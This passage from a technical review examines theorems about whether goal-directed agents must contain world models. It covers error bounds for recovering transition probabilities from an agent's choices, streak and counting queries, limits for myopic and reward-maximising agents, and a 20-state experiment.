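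The proof assumes that the agent handles each repetition as it would handle the goal on its own. But a goal-conditioned agent receives the long goal as a different goal, and could in principle act better on it. For example, an agent that errs on one particular goal and is perfect on all others keeps a fixed failure rate. The argument is therefore strong for agents with recurring weaknesses, which probably include most real agents, but it doesn't rule out every imperfect agent.

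The agents that Richens and colleagues trained did not meet the premise either, because each failed completely on some goal at every depth tested. The theorem therefore did not bound the errors of the models recovered from them, though those errors were still low on average. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the limit on every goal with a limit on the average shortfall. For agents that randomise, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* gives a bound that also shrinks like 1/√n, but only for failure rates below 0.5.

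### Certain and rare outcomes

Both p = 0 and p = 1 make p(1 − p) zero, so the general bound is zero too. The observer therefore recovers these probabilities exactly from any agent with δ below 1, not just from a perfect one. For an impossible outcome, betting on more than k successes would mean a failure rate of 1. (The remark at the end of the published proof names the wrong branch here, as the one the agent never chooses.)

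This exactness holds for the proof's version of the procedure, but the pseudocode is off by 1/(2n) at both extremes, where the theorem allows no error. For outcomes strictly between the extremes, the general bound applies to the estimate k*/n, so anyone who uses (k* − 1/2)/n has to add 1/(2n) to the bound.

An estimate of 0 can also mean that an outcome is merely rare, as with the breakdowns at ten attempts. Suppose one repair in a thousand blows a fuse, which sends the robot to the engineer's office. A perfect agent bets on at least one blown fuse only when that is more likely than none, which requires 0.999ⁿ to fall below 1/2. This takes 693 attempts, or a depth of 1,387. With 692 attempts or fewer, the recovered model gives blown fuses a probability of 0.

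An imperfect agent can ignore the fuse for longer. At δ = 0.5, it must take the outcome into account only once 0.999ⁿ falls below 1/3, which takes 1,099 attempts. At δ = 0.9, it takes 2,397 attempts, or a goal depth of 4,795. The number of attempts needed is roughly ln((2 − δ)/(1 − δ))/p, so an outcome that is ten times rarer requires goals about ten times as deep.

Even when a rare outcome appears in the model, its estimated probability can be far off. At 693 attempts, the perfect agent's switching point for the blown fuse is 1. The estimate is therefore 1/693, or about 0.0014, which is 44% too high. As Richens and colleagues note, dividing the bound by p shows that the relative error can be very large when p is small. To guarantee an estimate within 10% of the true value, an observer with a perfect agent needs 234 attempts for the repair with p = 0.3, but 99,900 for the blown fuse.

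Many unlikely outcomes can also add up to a large part of what an action does. Suppose an action moves the robot to one of a hundred other places, each with probability 0.01. With fifty attempts, the chance of never reaching one particular place is 0.99⁵⁰, about 0.61, so a perfect agent switches at k = 0 for each place. The observer therefore estimates each probability as 0, an error of only 0.01, which is well within the bound. But if the observer then finds the chance of staying put by subtraction, it gets 1, even though the action always moves the robot.

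Richens and colleagues interpret the loss of rare outcomes as showing that agents that are imperfect or plan only so far ahead need only a sparse model of the common transitions. Such a model may be enough for ordinary tasks. Omitting rare outcomes is a more serious problem for their proposal to extract models for safety checks, because someone checking a plan would want the model to include rare accidents. The observer can look for such accidents with longer queries, but the agent's answers are informative only if its failure rate stays below 1 at that depth.

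## Which goals the agent must be good at

Richens and colleagues state their theorem for an agent that stays within its failure rate on every goal up to depth N, but the proof uses hardly any of these goals. Even a tiny environment has a vast number of them. The robot's six state-action pairs form 64 sets, and each set can be paired with "now", "next" or "eventually", which gives 192 possible sub-goals and 36,864 sequences of two. Any collection of sequences counts as a goal, so the number of goals of depth 2 has more than 11,000 digits, although many of these goals are equivalent.

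### The family in the proof

To estimate one transition probability with n attempts, the observer needs at most n queries, one for each threshold k from 0 to n − 1. For the whole table, Nayebi gives a family of goals whose size is of order n × actions × states². For the robot and a hundred attempts, that is 100 × 2 × 9 = 1,800 goals, all of depth 201. The error bound holds even if the agent fails at every other goal, including all the shorter ones.

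The bound for a single estimate needs only the agent's answers for the two goals on either side of the switch, but the observer can't identify those goals in advance because their thresholds depend on p.

The queries about different transitions are also separate, so an agent that does well only on the queries about repairs still reveals how often repairs work. Lu and colleagues build on this by defining, for each transition, the set of goals whose best possible chance of success depends on that transition's probability and no other. They require competence only on those goals.

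The family contains few goals, but each is very long when written as a list of sequences. The two branches of a query together list every pattern of successes and failures in n attempts, so the goal width is 2ⁿ, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰ for a hundred attempts. Nayebi defines the same goals as counts, which fit on one line, but an agent that accepts goals only as lists of sequences would need the full list.

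### Streaks instead of counts

Richens and colleagues also give a simpler procedure, Algorithm 2, which they use in their experiments. Each of its queries has only two alternatives, a streak of successes and a streak of failures.

The observer first tests whether the probability p is above or below 0.5. For the robot's repair, the goal is "either open with 'repair' and then succeed at one attempt, or open with 'walk' and then fail at one attempt". The robot can meet the first option with probability at most 0.3 and the second with probability at most 0.7, so an optimal robot opens with 'walk', and the observer concludes that p is at most 0.5.

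The observer then fixes the streak of failures at n and varies the streak of successes. With n = 10, the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.028. The table shows the robot's choice as the streak of successes gets longer.

| Successes in a row, k | Chance of k successes | Chance of 10 failures | Optimal first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.028 | repair |
| 2 | 0.090 | 0.028 | repair |
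| 3 | 0.027 | 0.028 | walk |

The switching point k* is 3, because a streak of 2 successes was likelier than a streak of 10 failures, but a streak of 3 successes was less likely. The two chances would be equal somewhere between k = 2 and k = 3, so Algorithm 2 takes the midpoint and solves p^(k* − 1/2) = (1 − p)ⁿ. With these values, the equation is p^2.5 = (1 − p)^10, which gives p ≈ 0.276. If p had been above 0.5, the observer would have fixed the streak of successes at n, lengthened the streak of failures, and solved pⁿ = (1 − p)^(k* − 1/2).

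The published listing gives both branches the same first action, so the robot's first move would reveal nothing. The branches need different first actions, as in Algorithm 1.

The robot's three answers show that p is between 0.245 and 0.302. Algorithm 1 with ten attempts gives a wider range, 0.259 to 0.355. With a hundred attempts, Algorithm 2 gives k* = 30, an estimate of 0.299 and a range of 0.297 to 0.302. That range is about half as wide as the one from Algorithm 1 with a hundred attempts.

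Algorithm 2 does worse for extreme probabilities. For an impossible outcome, the robot always prefers the failures, so k* = 1, and with a hundred attempts the equation gives about 0.02 instead of 0. If 15 of 20 possible next states are impossible, these overestimates add up to about 0.3. The robot also switches only when the outcome is more common. With a hundred attempts, a perfect agent prefers one success to a hundred failures only if p is above about 0.033, whereas Algorithm 1 detects outcomes with p above 0.007.

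### Why goals of width two are enough

Richens and colleagues say that Algorithm 2 has weaker error bounds than Algorithm 1, but they don't derive them. Santiago Cifuentes proves a bound for such queries in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. He shows that an observer can recover every transition probability, with an error of order log n / n, from a deterministic agent with a failure rate below 0.5 on goals of width two (goals with two alternative sequences).

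Suppose a query offers r successes in a row against s failures in a row. An optimal agent chooses the successes only if pʳ is at least (1 − p)ˢ. Taking logarithms and dividing by log p, which is negative, turns this condition into

r/s ≤ log(1 − p) / log p.

Each answer therefore compares a fraction that the observer chose with an unknown ratio, log(1 − p)/log p. For the repair, this ratio is 0.296. It rises steadily from 0 to 1 as p rises from 0 to 0.5, so an observer who knows the ratio also knows p. The proof for a perfect agent goes as follows:

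1. The query with one success against one failure shows which side of 0.5 p is on. If p is above 0.5, the observer exchanges successes and failures and carries on as before.
2. The query with one success against n failures tests for rare outcomes. If the agent prefers the failures, p is at most (1 − p)ⁿ, and this is possible only if p is below roughly log n / n. The observer then estimates p as 0. If the agent prefers the success, p is at least 1/(n + 1).
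3. In that second case, the observer compares r successes with n failures for every r from 0 to n. The switch places the ratio in an interval of length 1/n.
4. To turn this into an interval for p, Cifuentes shows that the ratio rises with p at a rate of at least 1/(2|log p|). Since p is at least 1/(n + 1), the error in p is at most 2 log(n + 1)/n.

The logarithm appears because the ratio changes slowly when p is small. For any fixed p, the error shrinks like 1/n, and the factor log n matters only for outcomes so rare that n attempts can barely detect them.

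When an imperfect agent chooses the successes, the observer learns only that pʳ is at least (1 − δ)(1 − p)ˢ. This can move the agent's switching point by at most |log(1 − δ)|/|log p| attempts. For the robot's repair at δ = 0.5, that is 0.58 of an attempt, however long the streaks are. The published error formula divides this part by n once too often, which doesn't change the order. An imperfect agent may also put p on the wrong side of 0.5 in the opening query. With δ below 0.5, its answer still guarantees that p is at most 2/3, with successes and failures swapped if necessary. The ratio can then reach 2.7, so the observer must try streaks of up to 3n successes, which raises the goal depth from 2n + 1 to 6n + 1. Cifuentes thinks the method probably works for any δ below 1 and sets the limit at 0.5 to keep the proof simple.

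He calls the theorem a clear improvement on the original because its goals are simpler and log n / n shrinks faster than 1/√n. The goals are certainly simpler. The number of goals of width two grows exponentially with depth, while the number of all goals grows doubly exponentially. At depth 2 the robot has about 680 million goals with at most two alternatives, but the number of all its goals has eleven thousand digits. The gain in accuracy is less clear. For a perfect agent, Algorithm 1 already has an error of at most 1/n, which is smaller than log n / n. For an imperfect agent, the streak queries give sharper estimates, but only because the same failure rate is much harder to reach on them.

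### What short goals cost

The next table compares the two kinds of query for the robot's repair, with p = 0.3 and a hundred attempts.

| | Counting queries (Algorithm 1) | Streak queries (Algorithm 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences in each goal | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 2 |
| Best possible chance near the switching point | 0.55 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Range for p from a perfect agent | 0.296 to 0.306 | 0.297 to 0.302 |
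| Outcomes missing from a perfect agent's model | p below 0.007 | p below 0.033 |
| Failure rate of a robot that plans perfectly but takes p to be 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.81 |

The last row shows why a failure rate means different things for the two. The robot that believes p is 0.31 prefers 31 successes to a hundred failures, although the failures are about five times as likely, so its chance of success is 81% below the best possible. The absolute loss is tiny because neither streak will happen in practice, but the failure rate measures relative loss. With a thousand attempts, the same small error in p brings the failure rate within a billionth of 1. An agent that keeps its failure rate within δ = 0.5 on long streak queries must therefore know p very precisely.

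On counting queries, the chances of the two branches add up to 1, so the better one has a chance of at least 0.5. An observer can let the robot carry out such a goal a few hundred times and see how often it succeeds. If it succeeds 55% of the time, its failure rate on that goal can't be above 0.45, since no agent can succeed more than 100% of the time. This check doesn't work in practice for streak queries, because success is too rare. A hundred successful repairs in a row have a chance of 0.3¹⁰⁰, about 5 × 10⁻⁵³, and even the likelier streak, a hundred failures, happens only about once in 3 × 10¹⁵ tries. An observer who never sees the robot succeed learns nothing about its failure rate. An agent that learned only from its own successes could hardly learn to answer these queries either, since it would almost never succeed.

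The queries that Lu and colleagues use, with exactly k successes against exactly k + 1, fall between these two. Near the switching point, the best possible chance of achieving the goal is about 0.09. An observer could still measure this, but each goal lists about 10²⁶ sequences.

Checking competence on counting queries with three hundred trials of a hundred attempts would show the observer 30,000 repairs. The fraction that worked would typically give p to within 0.003, without using the robot's choices. The theorem therefore gives the observer new information only if the evidence of competence comes from elsewhere, such as the agent's record on other goals.

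### Do the goals build in the answer?

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, accept the theorem but object to its premise. They think the class of goals "feels unnatural" and that succeeding at these goals amounts to modelling the individual transition probabilities. They prefer to study agents that maximise a reward, the usual kind of goal in reinforcement learning.

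Cifuentes makes this objection more precise. The goals in the proof require the robot to judge which of two events is more likely, but not to move cleverly. Suppose the robot picks every action after its first by tossing a coin. Sooner or later it will try to repair the broken machine, and that attempt works with probability 0.3, like any other. Walking away from the machine doesn't count as an attempt, and the goal sets no deadline, so the robot completes its n attempts with probability 1. Its chance of meeting the goal is therefore as high as that of a robot that always takes the shortest route.

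The agent's failure rate on these goals can therefore depend entirely on its first move, and the agent gets that move right if it knows whether p is above or below a cut-off. For such an agent, being competent on the whole family of goals is the same as correctly answering a series of questions about p, so the theorem's premise is very close to its conclusion.

An agent can have this kind of competence without ordinary competence, and the reverse. Suppose one robot stores the correct opening move for each query and otherwise chooses its moves by coin toss. Its failure rate is 0 on the whole family, but if its goal is to be in the office at the next step, it leaves the broken machine only half the time and falls 50% short of the optimum. Another robot repairs the machine whenever it is broken. That is the best way to keep the machine working whether repairs succeed 30% or 3% of the time, so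 the robot can do its job perfectly without any information about p.

Lu and colleagues' procedure for finding the transitions on which an agent is reliable also has to start from the true transition probability, or a good estimate of it. They use this outside reference only for the test, and use only the agent's answers for the recovery itself. They prove that the test needs an outside reference, because whenever an agent exceeds the permitted failure rate on a set of goals, there is a wrong model of the environment in which the same behaviour would stay within that rate.

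Richens and colleagues first reply that the goals are easy. They describe them as "simple either-or navigation tasks" with a single agent, which an agent with a wide range of abilities should be able to handle. Their conference poster, *General agents need world models*, refers to "a wide variety of simple goal-directed tasks". They also suggest that such tasks could explain how animals came to have world models. An animal that had to get them right at the first try, perhaps because failure meant death, would have to satisfy a regret bound and so learn how its environment works.

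This reply is right about the movement, since tossing coins is enough, but the opening choice is harder. At k = 29 with a hundred attempts, the robot has to recognise that more than 29 successes (probability 0.54) is likelier than 29 or fewer (0.46). In one of the branches, the agent also has to keep trying something and mostly fail, a goal few people would give a robot. An animal choosing between two dangerous paths needs to know which is safer, but that choice shows only which of two probabilities is larger. Measuring either probability to within 0.01 takes a long series of finely graded choices about the same action.

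If a general agent is one that is good at every goal up to depth 201, it can handle the queries by definition. An agent called general because it can follow many kinds of instruction might not be able to, and would have to be tested.

Lu and colleagues provide some evidence that competence on ordinary tasks and competence on the queries go together. They trained an agent by random exploration in a maze with 625 states, then used the queries to test which transitions it was reliable on. When they placed a key and a door at transitions that passed, the agent fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that failed, it wandered and often got stuck in loops. But this agent used an explicit model of the maze both to answer the queries and to plan its routes, so any gap in the model would affect both. The experiment can't show whether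 an agent without an explicit model would do well on ordinary tasks and badly on the queries.

The second reply is that other sets of goals are probably sufficient too. Richens and colleagues point to the set in Algorithm 2, and they expect that tasks outside their class of goals would also work. Later results partly support this. But the streak queries and the exact-count queries are shorter or sharper versions of the original ones. The agent still attempts a single named action n times and bets on the outcomes, so the objection applies to them as well. Nayebi, who also treats the goals as bets, relates them to older methods for eliciting probabilities, such as scoring rules for forecasts. He also observes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test.

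In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, including Richens, (2026) show that single-step goals, such as reaching a particular place, are enough if the observer can read the agent's Q-values. They call these goals more realistic than the multi-step goals of the 2025 theorem. A Q-value is the agent's estimate of the total future reward from taking a given action in a given state when pursuing a given goal, with later rewards counting for less.

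For each goal, the Q-value of an action is the average value of the states it might lead to, weighted by their transition probabilities. The observer can calculate each state's value from the reward, the agent's policy and its other Q-values. Each goal therefore gives one linear equation in the unknown transition probabilities. The robot's environment has three states, so three goals (being beside the broken machine, beside the working machine and in the office) generally give enough equations to solve for the probability of every outcome of an action. If only the next step counts, the Q-value of "repair" for the goal "be beside the working machine" is the probability that repairing leads there, 0.3.

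Letcher and colleagues found that fewer goals than the theory requires could be enough to recover a transition model. They trained agents to move a simulated two-jointed arm to four target positions and recovered a highly accurate model of how the arm moves. A policy trained only inside that model was nearly optimal at goals the original agent had never practised, including reaching a target speed. Across networks of different sizes, the agents that performed better also contained more accurate models.

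This partly answers the objection that only artificial goals will work. But Q-values are numbers that already combine probabilities and rewards, whereas a choice shows only which is largest. Letcher and colleagues also leave out agents that don't learn Q-values. None of these results identifies a set of everyday goals for which the agent's choices alone would determine the transition probabilities, so an observer who sees only choices still has to rely on the betting goals.

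## Agents with only immediate goals or a single reward

The observer depends on having many betting goals, each with several sub-goals. Two results cover agents without these features, one with only goals about the very next state and the other with a single reward to maximise. Each agent's choices reveal something about the environment but do not determine the transition model.

### Goals about the next state

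At depth 1, the bound in Theorem 1 divides by N − 1 = 0, so it allows any error. Richens and colleagues show in their Theorem 2 that this is a real limit rather than a weakness of the proof.

The theorem concerns myopic agents, whose goals all have the form "at the next step, be in one of these states". A goal can also name the action to take on arrival, but that action is always available, so only the set of states matters. For each goal, an optimal myopic agent picks the action most likely to lead to a state in the set.

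The proof considers an environment in which all actions have the same effect. Every action then has the same chance of meeting any given goal, so every choice is optimal. An optimal agent in such an environment could therefore make any choices the observer sees. The shared transition probabilities can have any value, so the observer can't rule out any value for any single transition probability.

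Environments in which the actions do differ cause the same problem. Suppose the robot is beside the broken machine, and the observer tries every possible set of next states. The robot walks if the set includes the office and repairs if it doesn't (all three states together, or none, make the choice irrelevant). An optimal robot would give the same answers in each of these environments:

| Environment | Repair leads to broken / working / office | Walk leads to broken / working / office |
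|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.70 / 0.30 / 0 | 0.10 / 0 / 0.90 |
| Repairs almost never work | 0.12 / 0.01 / 0.87 | 0.10 / 0 / 0.90 |
| Repairs almost always work | 0.02 / 0.98 / 0 | 0 / 0.97 / 0.03 |

In the running example, repairing instead of walking changes the three chances by +0.6, +0.3 and −0.9. In the other two environments, the changes are +0.02, +0.01 and −0.03, which are in the same proportions but thirty times smaller. The robot's answer depends only on whether the changes for the states in the set add up to more or less than zero. We can therefore use its choices to rank the actions for each set of states, but not to find how large the differences are or how likely any outcome is.

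Richens and colleagues state that the only bound on the error is the trivial one, 1, which holds for any estimate because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. Even without an agent, an observer who always guesses 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.5. They add that no procedure can "even partially determine" the transition probabilities. This is true of each probability on its own, but the choices do rule out some combinations. For example, they exclude every environment in which walking is more likely than repairing to lead to a working machine. If the observer already knew that walking leads to the office with probability 0.9, the observer could also infer from the robot's choices that repairing leads there with probability at most 0.9.

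### What a second sub-goal adds

The observer can bound a single probability using goals that are settled at the next step, if those goals name the first action. Consider the goal "either repair now and be beside the working machine next, or walk now and be anywhere else next", which has depth 2. In the third environment in the table, the first option has probability 0.98 and the second 0.03, so the robot repairs. From this choice, the observer can infer that the chances of reaching the working machine by repairing and by walking add up to at least 1. The observer also knows from the immediate goal "be beside the working machine next" that repairing has the larger chance, so that chance must be at least 0.5.

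In the running example, the robot would walk, which shows that the two probabilities add up to at most 1. The observer then learns that walking leads to the working machine with probability at most 0.5, but gets no such bound for repairing. The betting goals avoid this problem because both branches depend on the same transition. With ten attempts at a repair, the switching point is 3 in the running example. It would be 0 if repairs almost never worked and 10 if they almost always did.

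A longer horizon doesn't help the observer if goals and rewards depend only on states. If all actions have the same effect, every policy is optimal for such goals and rewards. An observer who can't rule out that kind of environment therefore can't use them to bound any single transition probability. A goal that depends on the first action is still informative even in such an environment, because that action determines which outcome the agent needs afterwards.

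Nayebi connects the limits of immediate goals with Conant and Ashby's 1970 good regulator theorem. The theorem is often taken to mean that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that it shows only that a controller that minimises the entropy (disorder) of its environment follows a deterministic policy, which could be to take the same action in every state. Nayebi notes that such trivial policies can be good enough for immediate control but fail once a task requires several coordinated steps. His example of a "purely myopic" goal is a bet on a single attempt. This is slightly more demanding than the goals in Theorem 2, since the agent's answer shows whether the tested probability is above or below 0.5.

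### One optimal policy for one reward

Harwood and colleagues, who prefer rewards to the betting goals, asked how much an observer learns about an environment from a policy that is optimal for one reward. They published the paper in February 2026 as *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers* and revised it in July under a new title.

The observer starts with a uniform prior, which treats all possible transition tables as equally likely. The observer then learns which action the agent takes in each state, and that these choices maximise a known reward. The reward depends on the state and can be any function that is not constant. The agent is deterministic and chooses its action from the current state alone. Harwood and colleagues prove that the policy then carries exactly

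|S| log₂ |A| bits

of information about the environment, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. One bit is the information that halves the volume of tables that are still possible. The result holds whether the agent maximises discounted reward (where later rewards count for less), total reward over a fixed number of steps, or average reward over an unlimited time. If the fixed number of steps is one, every state must have some chance of being the starting state, since otherwise some of the agent's choices would never matter.

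The proof has three steps:

1. **Ties almost never happen.** For any two policies, Harwood and colleagues construct an environment in which one earns more than the other. The difference between their rewards is a real analytic function of the transition probabilities, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. The tables for which two policies tie therefore have probability zero under the prior.
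2. **Every policy is optimal in an equal share of environments.** Take one policy that repairs beside the broken machine and another that walks there, with no other difference between them. Now swap the effects of the two actions in that state, so that "walk" mends the machine with probability 0.3 and "repair" takes the robot to the office with probability 0.9. The second policy now does exactly what the first did before the swap. If the first was optimal in the old environment, the second is optimal in the new one. Swapping entries in a table doesn't change volumes, so the two policies are optimal in equal volumes of environments. The same argument works for any pair of policies.
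3. **The observer learns which share contains the environment.** There are |A| to the power |S| policies, so each share is that fraction of the whole. The logarithm of their number is the information gained.

The robot has 2³ = 8 possible policies, so its policy carries 3 bits. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, a policy carries 20 × log₂ 5, or about 46 bits. Of the 2,000 probabilities in that environment's transition table, 1,900 are free, because the last one in each row follows from the others. The policy narrows the possible tables to one part in 95 trillion, but if this information were spread evenly over the 1,900 numbers, it would shrink the range of each by only about 1.7%. This reduction is even smaller in larger environments, because the number of bits grows in proportion to the number of states, while the number of free entries grows roughly with its square.

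A perfect agent's answers to counting queries reveal far more than the single-reward policy's fixed 46 bits. With a hundred attempts per query, they place each of the 1,900 numbers in a range about 0.01 wide, which gives roughly 7,000 bits under the same uniform prior. Each doubling of the number of attempts adds about one more bit per number.

A memoryless deterministic policy here consists of 20 choices among 5 actions, so it can carry at most about 46 bits. Harwood and colleagues prove this upper limit for any prior. Their main result is that optimal policies reach the limit for every non-constant reward. The reward affects only what the information is about. If the robot is rewarded for being beside the working machine, its choice beside the broken machine shows that repairing is better for that purpose. If it is rewarded for being in the office, the same choice shows that walking is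 better.

### How a choice can carry information without giving a bound

The theorem on rewards also covers an agent that looks only one step ahead, provided it can start in any state. This is compatible with Theorem 2 because Richens and colleagues ask which values of a probability remain possible, while Harwood and colleagues ask how much the observer's beliefs change on average.

Suppose the robot wants only to be beside the working machine at the next step, and it chooses to repair. Under the uniform prior, the observer's expected probability that a repair succeeds rises from 0.33 to 0.47, and the expected probability that walking leads to a working machine falls from 0.33 to 0.20. The choice provides one bit of information, but each probability could still be any value between 0 and 1. In the running example, the true values are 0.3 and 0, so the first estimate has moved away from its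 true value and the second has moved towards it.

The number of bits therefore depends on the prior. Harwood and colleagues extend the theorem to any prior that stays the same when someone relabels the actions. An observer who knows what "repair" and "walk" mean would probably not have such a prior. If the observer was already 90% sure that repairing was the better choice, the robot's choice would carry about 0.47 bits on average instead of 1.

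The prior also matters when actions tie. In the running example, the robot's two actions have the same effect beside the working machine, so its choice there is arbitrary. The uniform prior gives such environments probability zero, so an observer with that prior would take the choice as evidence that one action is better. These environments still matter because useless or equivalent actions are common in practice.

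### Comparing the assumptions

| | Theorem 1 | Theorem 2 | Theorem on rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's goals | many multi-step goals that name actions | every goal about the next state | one reward that depends on the state |
| Required performance | failure rate below 1 on every goal | exactly optimal | exactly optimal |
| Observer's prior | none | none | treats the actions alike |
| What the observer learns | every transition probability, with a known margin of error | a ranking of actions for each set of next states | \|S\| log₂ \|A\| bits about the whole table |

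Harwood and colleagues require only one goal, but need exact optimality and a prior. The reward result doesn't cover the betting goals, because those refer to particular actions. Swapping the effects of "repair" and "walk", for example, would change the chance of achieving a goal about repairing, because the goal would still refer to the action called "repair".

Exact optimality is demanding, and Harwood and colleagues leave open how many bits a nearly optimal policy would carry. *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning* (2024) handles near-optimal behaviour by assuming that an expert maximises a known reward and that the observer can tell which actions are nearly as good as the best. Any candidate transition table must then make the values of the good actions differ by at most ε, and make every other action worse by at least ε. If the reward is 1 for a working machine at the next step, and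 walking is worse than repairing by at least 0.1, then repairing must work with probability at least 0.1. The known gap excludes environments in which all actions have the same effect, so this observer gets a bound that the myopic agent's choices can't provide.

More goals can also narrow down the possible transition models. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a similar effect for learned models. Planning methods use Bellman updates, which calculate the value of a state from its reward and the average value of the states that may follow. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and value functions if they give the same updates for every policy and function in the set. With a small set, many wrong models can be equivalent to the true one, but adding policies and functions eventually leaves only the true model. These updates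 are numbers, like Q-values, so they reveal more than choices do.

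## A trained agent in a 20-state environment

The results so far all assume a certain level of agent performance. Richens and colleagues also ran the recovery procedure on agents that had learned from limited experience and had no guaranteed failure rate. These agents violated the theorem's main assumption, yet the observer still recovered a fairly accurate transition model. However, each agent already had a transition model and planned with it, which limits what we can conclude from the experiment.

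### The agents and the queries

Richens and colleagues randomly generated an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each action in each state has at most five possible outcomes, so at least 1,500 of the 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state are impossible. This restriction makes navigation harder, because if every action could lead to any state, any policy would eventually reach any given state.

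Each agent estimated a table of transition probabilities from its own run of random actions, which was between 500 and 10,000 steps long. There were eleven run lengths and ten agents for each length.

The observer used Algorithm 2, which asks the agent to choose between a streak of successes and a streak of failures. (The conference poster, *General agents need world models*, names Algorithm 1 instead.) To answer a query, the agent looked up its estimate of p in a table and used it to compare the probabilities of the two streaks. It first took the action for the more likely streak, then used the same table to plan a route to the tested state. The observer could not see the table.

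Richens and colleagues repeated the procedure at ten maximum goal depths, from 10 to 600. They measured how far each recovered probability was from the true one, and how far the agent's chance of success on each query fell short of the best possible.

### How accurate the recovered models were

The table gives the mean error for some of the settings, averaged over the ten agents.

| Training steps | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 100 | Depth 200 | Depth 600 |
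|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.156 | 0.155 | 0.155 |
| 1,000 | 0.137 | 0.108 | 0.106 | 0.105 | 0.104 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.074 | 0.073 | 0.072 |
| 4,000 | 0.088 | 0.054 | 0.051 | 0.050 | 0.049 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.032 | 0.031 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals reduce the error at first, especially for well-trained agents. With 10,000 training steps, the error halves between depth 10 and depth 50, while with 500 steps it barely changes. Beyond depth 100, the error falls by no more than 0.002 at any level of training, although the theorem's bound for a fixed failure rate would shrink by a factor of about 2.5 between depth 100 and depth 600.

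The early gains come from finer queries. A maximum depth of 10 allows only four attempts, so Algorithm 2 returns the same estimate, about 0.19, for every outcome that the agent considers less likely than about 0.28. A depth of 200 allows 99 attempts, and the answers locate an agent's estimate of 0.2 within a range less than 0.01 wide. At that depth the observer can read the agent's table quite precisely, so most of the remaining error must already be in the table.

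This remaining error shrinks with training as that explanation predicts. Like errors in counted frequencies, it falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of steps, for example from 0.104 at 1,000 steps to 0.049 at 4,000. An agent with 10,000 steps has tried each action in each state about 100 times on average. If an outcome has a true chance of 0.2, its frequency in 100 tries is off by 0.032 on average, almost exactly the error of the recovered models. With 500 steps, the agent has about five tries per action and state, and the same calculation gives 0.13. The reported error is a little higher, 0.155, perhaps because a random run visits some states much more often than others.

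An observer who had recorded the agent's training run and counted the outcomes could therefore have built a table about as good as the recovered one. The procedure is useful when the observer has the agent but not its training data.

### What an average error of 0.031 means

Whether 0.031 is a small error depends on which transitions the average includes. Richens and colleagues describe it as an average over all combinations of state, action and next state. The 20 probabilities for any one action in any one state add up to 1, so their average is 0.05. Guessing 0 for every probability would therefore give a mean error of exactly 0.05. The models recovered from agents with fewer than 4,000 training steps would be less accurate than that guess.

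But the reported errors seem too large for such an average. Two tables whose rows each add up to 1 can differ by at most 0.1 on average over 20 outcomes. Long queries add very little error, so a mean error of 0.155 over all 20 is very unlikely. The averages probably cover only the outcomes that can occur, at most five for each action and state. The true probabilities of those outcomes average at least 0.2, so guessing 0 for each would give a mean error of at least 0.2. By comparison, 0.031 is a good result.

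On this reading, the figures leave out the errors on impossible outcomes, whose probabilities Algorithm 2 always overestimates. An observer who doesn't know which outcomes are impossible could remove many of these errors by setting very small estimates to 0, but this would also set the estimates for some rare outcomes to 0.

### Failing completely on some goals

Richens and colleagues found that the agent had a failure rate of 1 on some goals at every depth and amount of training, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the recovered model.

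Streak queries can easily cause such failures, even when the agent's table is nearly right. Suppose an agent has tried an action 100 times and seen a certain outcome 25 times, though its true probability is 0.2. Given a choice between 20 successes in a row and 100 failures in a row, the agent chooses the successes. The failures are actually about 19,000 times as likely, so its chance of reaching the goal is more than 99.99% below the best possible. The observer's error is only 0.05, however, because the agent switches at a streak of 21 successes instead of 14, and Algorithm 2 returns about 0.25.

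At short depths, an agent has to make a bigger mistake to fail this badly. For example, it might have tried an action only once and seen an outcome whose true probability is 0.1. If it concludes that this outcome always happens, it will choose four successes in a row, which has probability 0.0001, over one failure, which has probability 0.9. Even after a long random run, an agent may have tried some actions very few times.

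Because a maximum over all goals is so sensitive to such mistakes, Richens and colleagues also measured average regret, the mean shortfall over the goals the algorithm gave the agent. They conclude that the observer can still recover the transition probabilities accurately if the agent's average regret is fairly low on deep goals. This fits their results, but the average depends on which queries it includes. An agent with a slightly wrong estimate fails only on the queries between the correct switching point and its own, so adding easy queries would lower its average regret without making its table more accurate.

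### Why the error fell with goal depth

Richens and colleagues plot the mean error against the goal depth at which the agents' average regret is 0.04. They estimate this depth for each agent by fitting a line to its average regret at different depths. The error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the depth, as is the theorem's bound.

However, the agents that can handle deeper goals have also had more training, which improves their tables. With training held fixed, the error stops falling after about depth 100. The plot therefore shows that agents with better tables handle deeper goals, as the theorem would lead us to expect, but not that asking a given agent deeper questions keeps improving the recovered model.

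The paper's second plot, of mean error against average regret at depth 50, has the same limitation. Both quantities depend on the quality of the agent's table, so both improve as the agent trains.

The experiment also doesn't test whether a model-free agent would contain a transition table, because its agents had explicit models. Each agent answered a query by putting a number from its table into a formula, and the observer reversed the formula. The results confirm that the procedure can recover a table from behaviour, even an inaccurate table.

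### The agent's beliefs and the true environment

Although the theorem guarantees nothing about these agents' performance in the real environment, the variant for an agent that performs well according to its own model, M, does apply to them. Richens and colleagues require that, for every goal up to the given depth,

chance, according to M, that the agent meets the goal ≥ (1 − δ) × the best possible chance according to M.

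The failure rate δ now measures how well the agent plans using M, so a poor planner has a larger δ even if M is perfectly accurate. The same error bound now applies to the probabilities in M. An agent that always picks the streak it considers more likely has δ = 0 for the query's first move, whatever its table contains.

The total error therefore has two parts:

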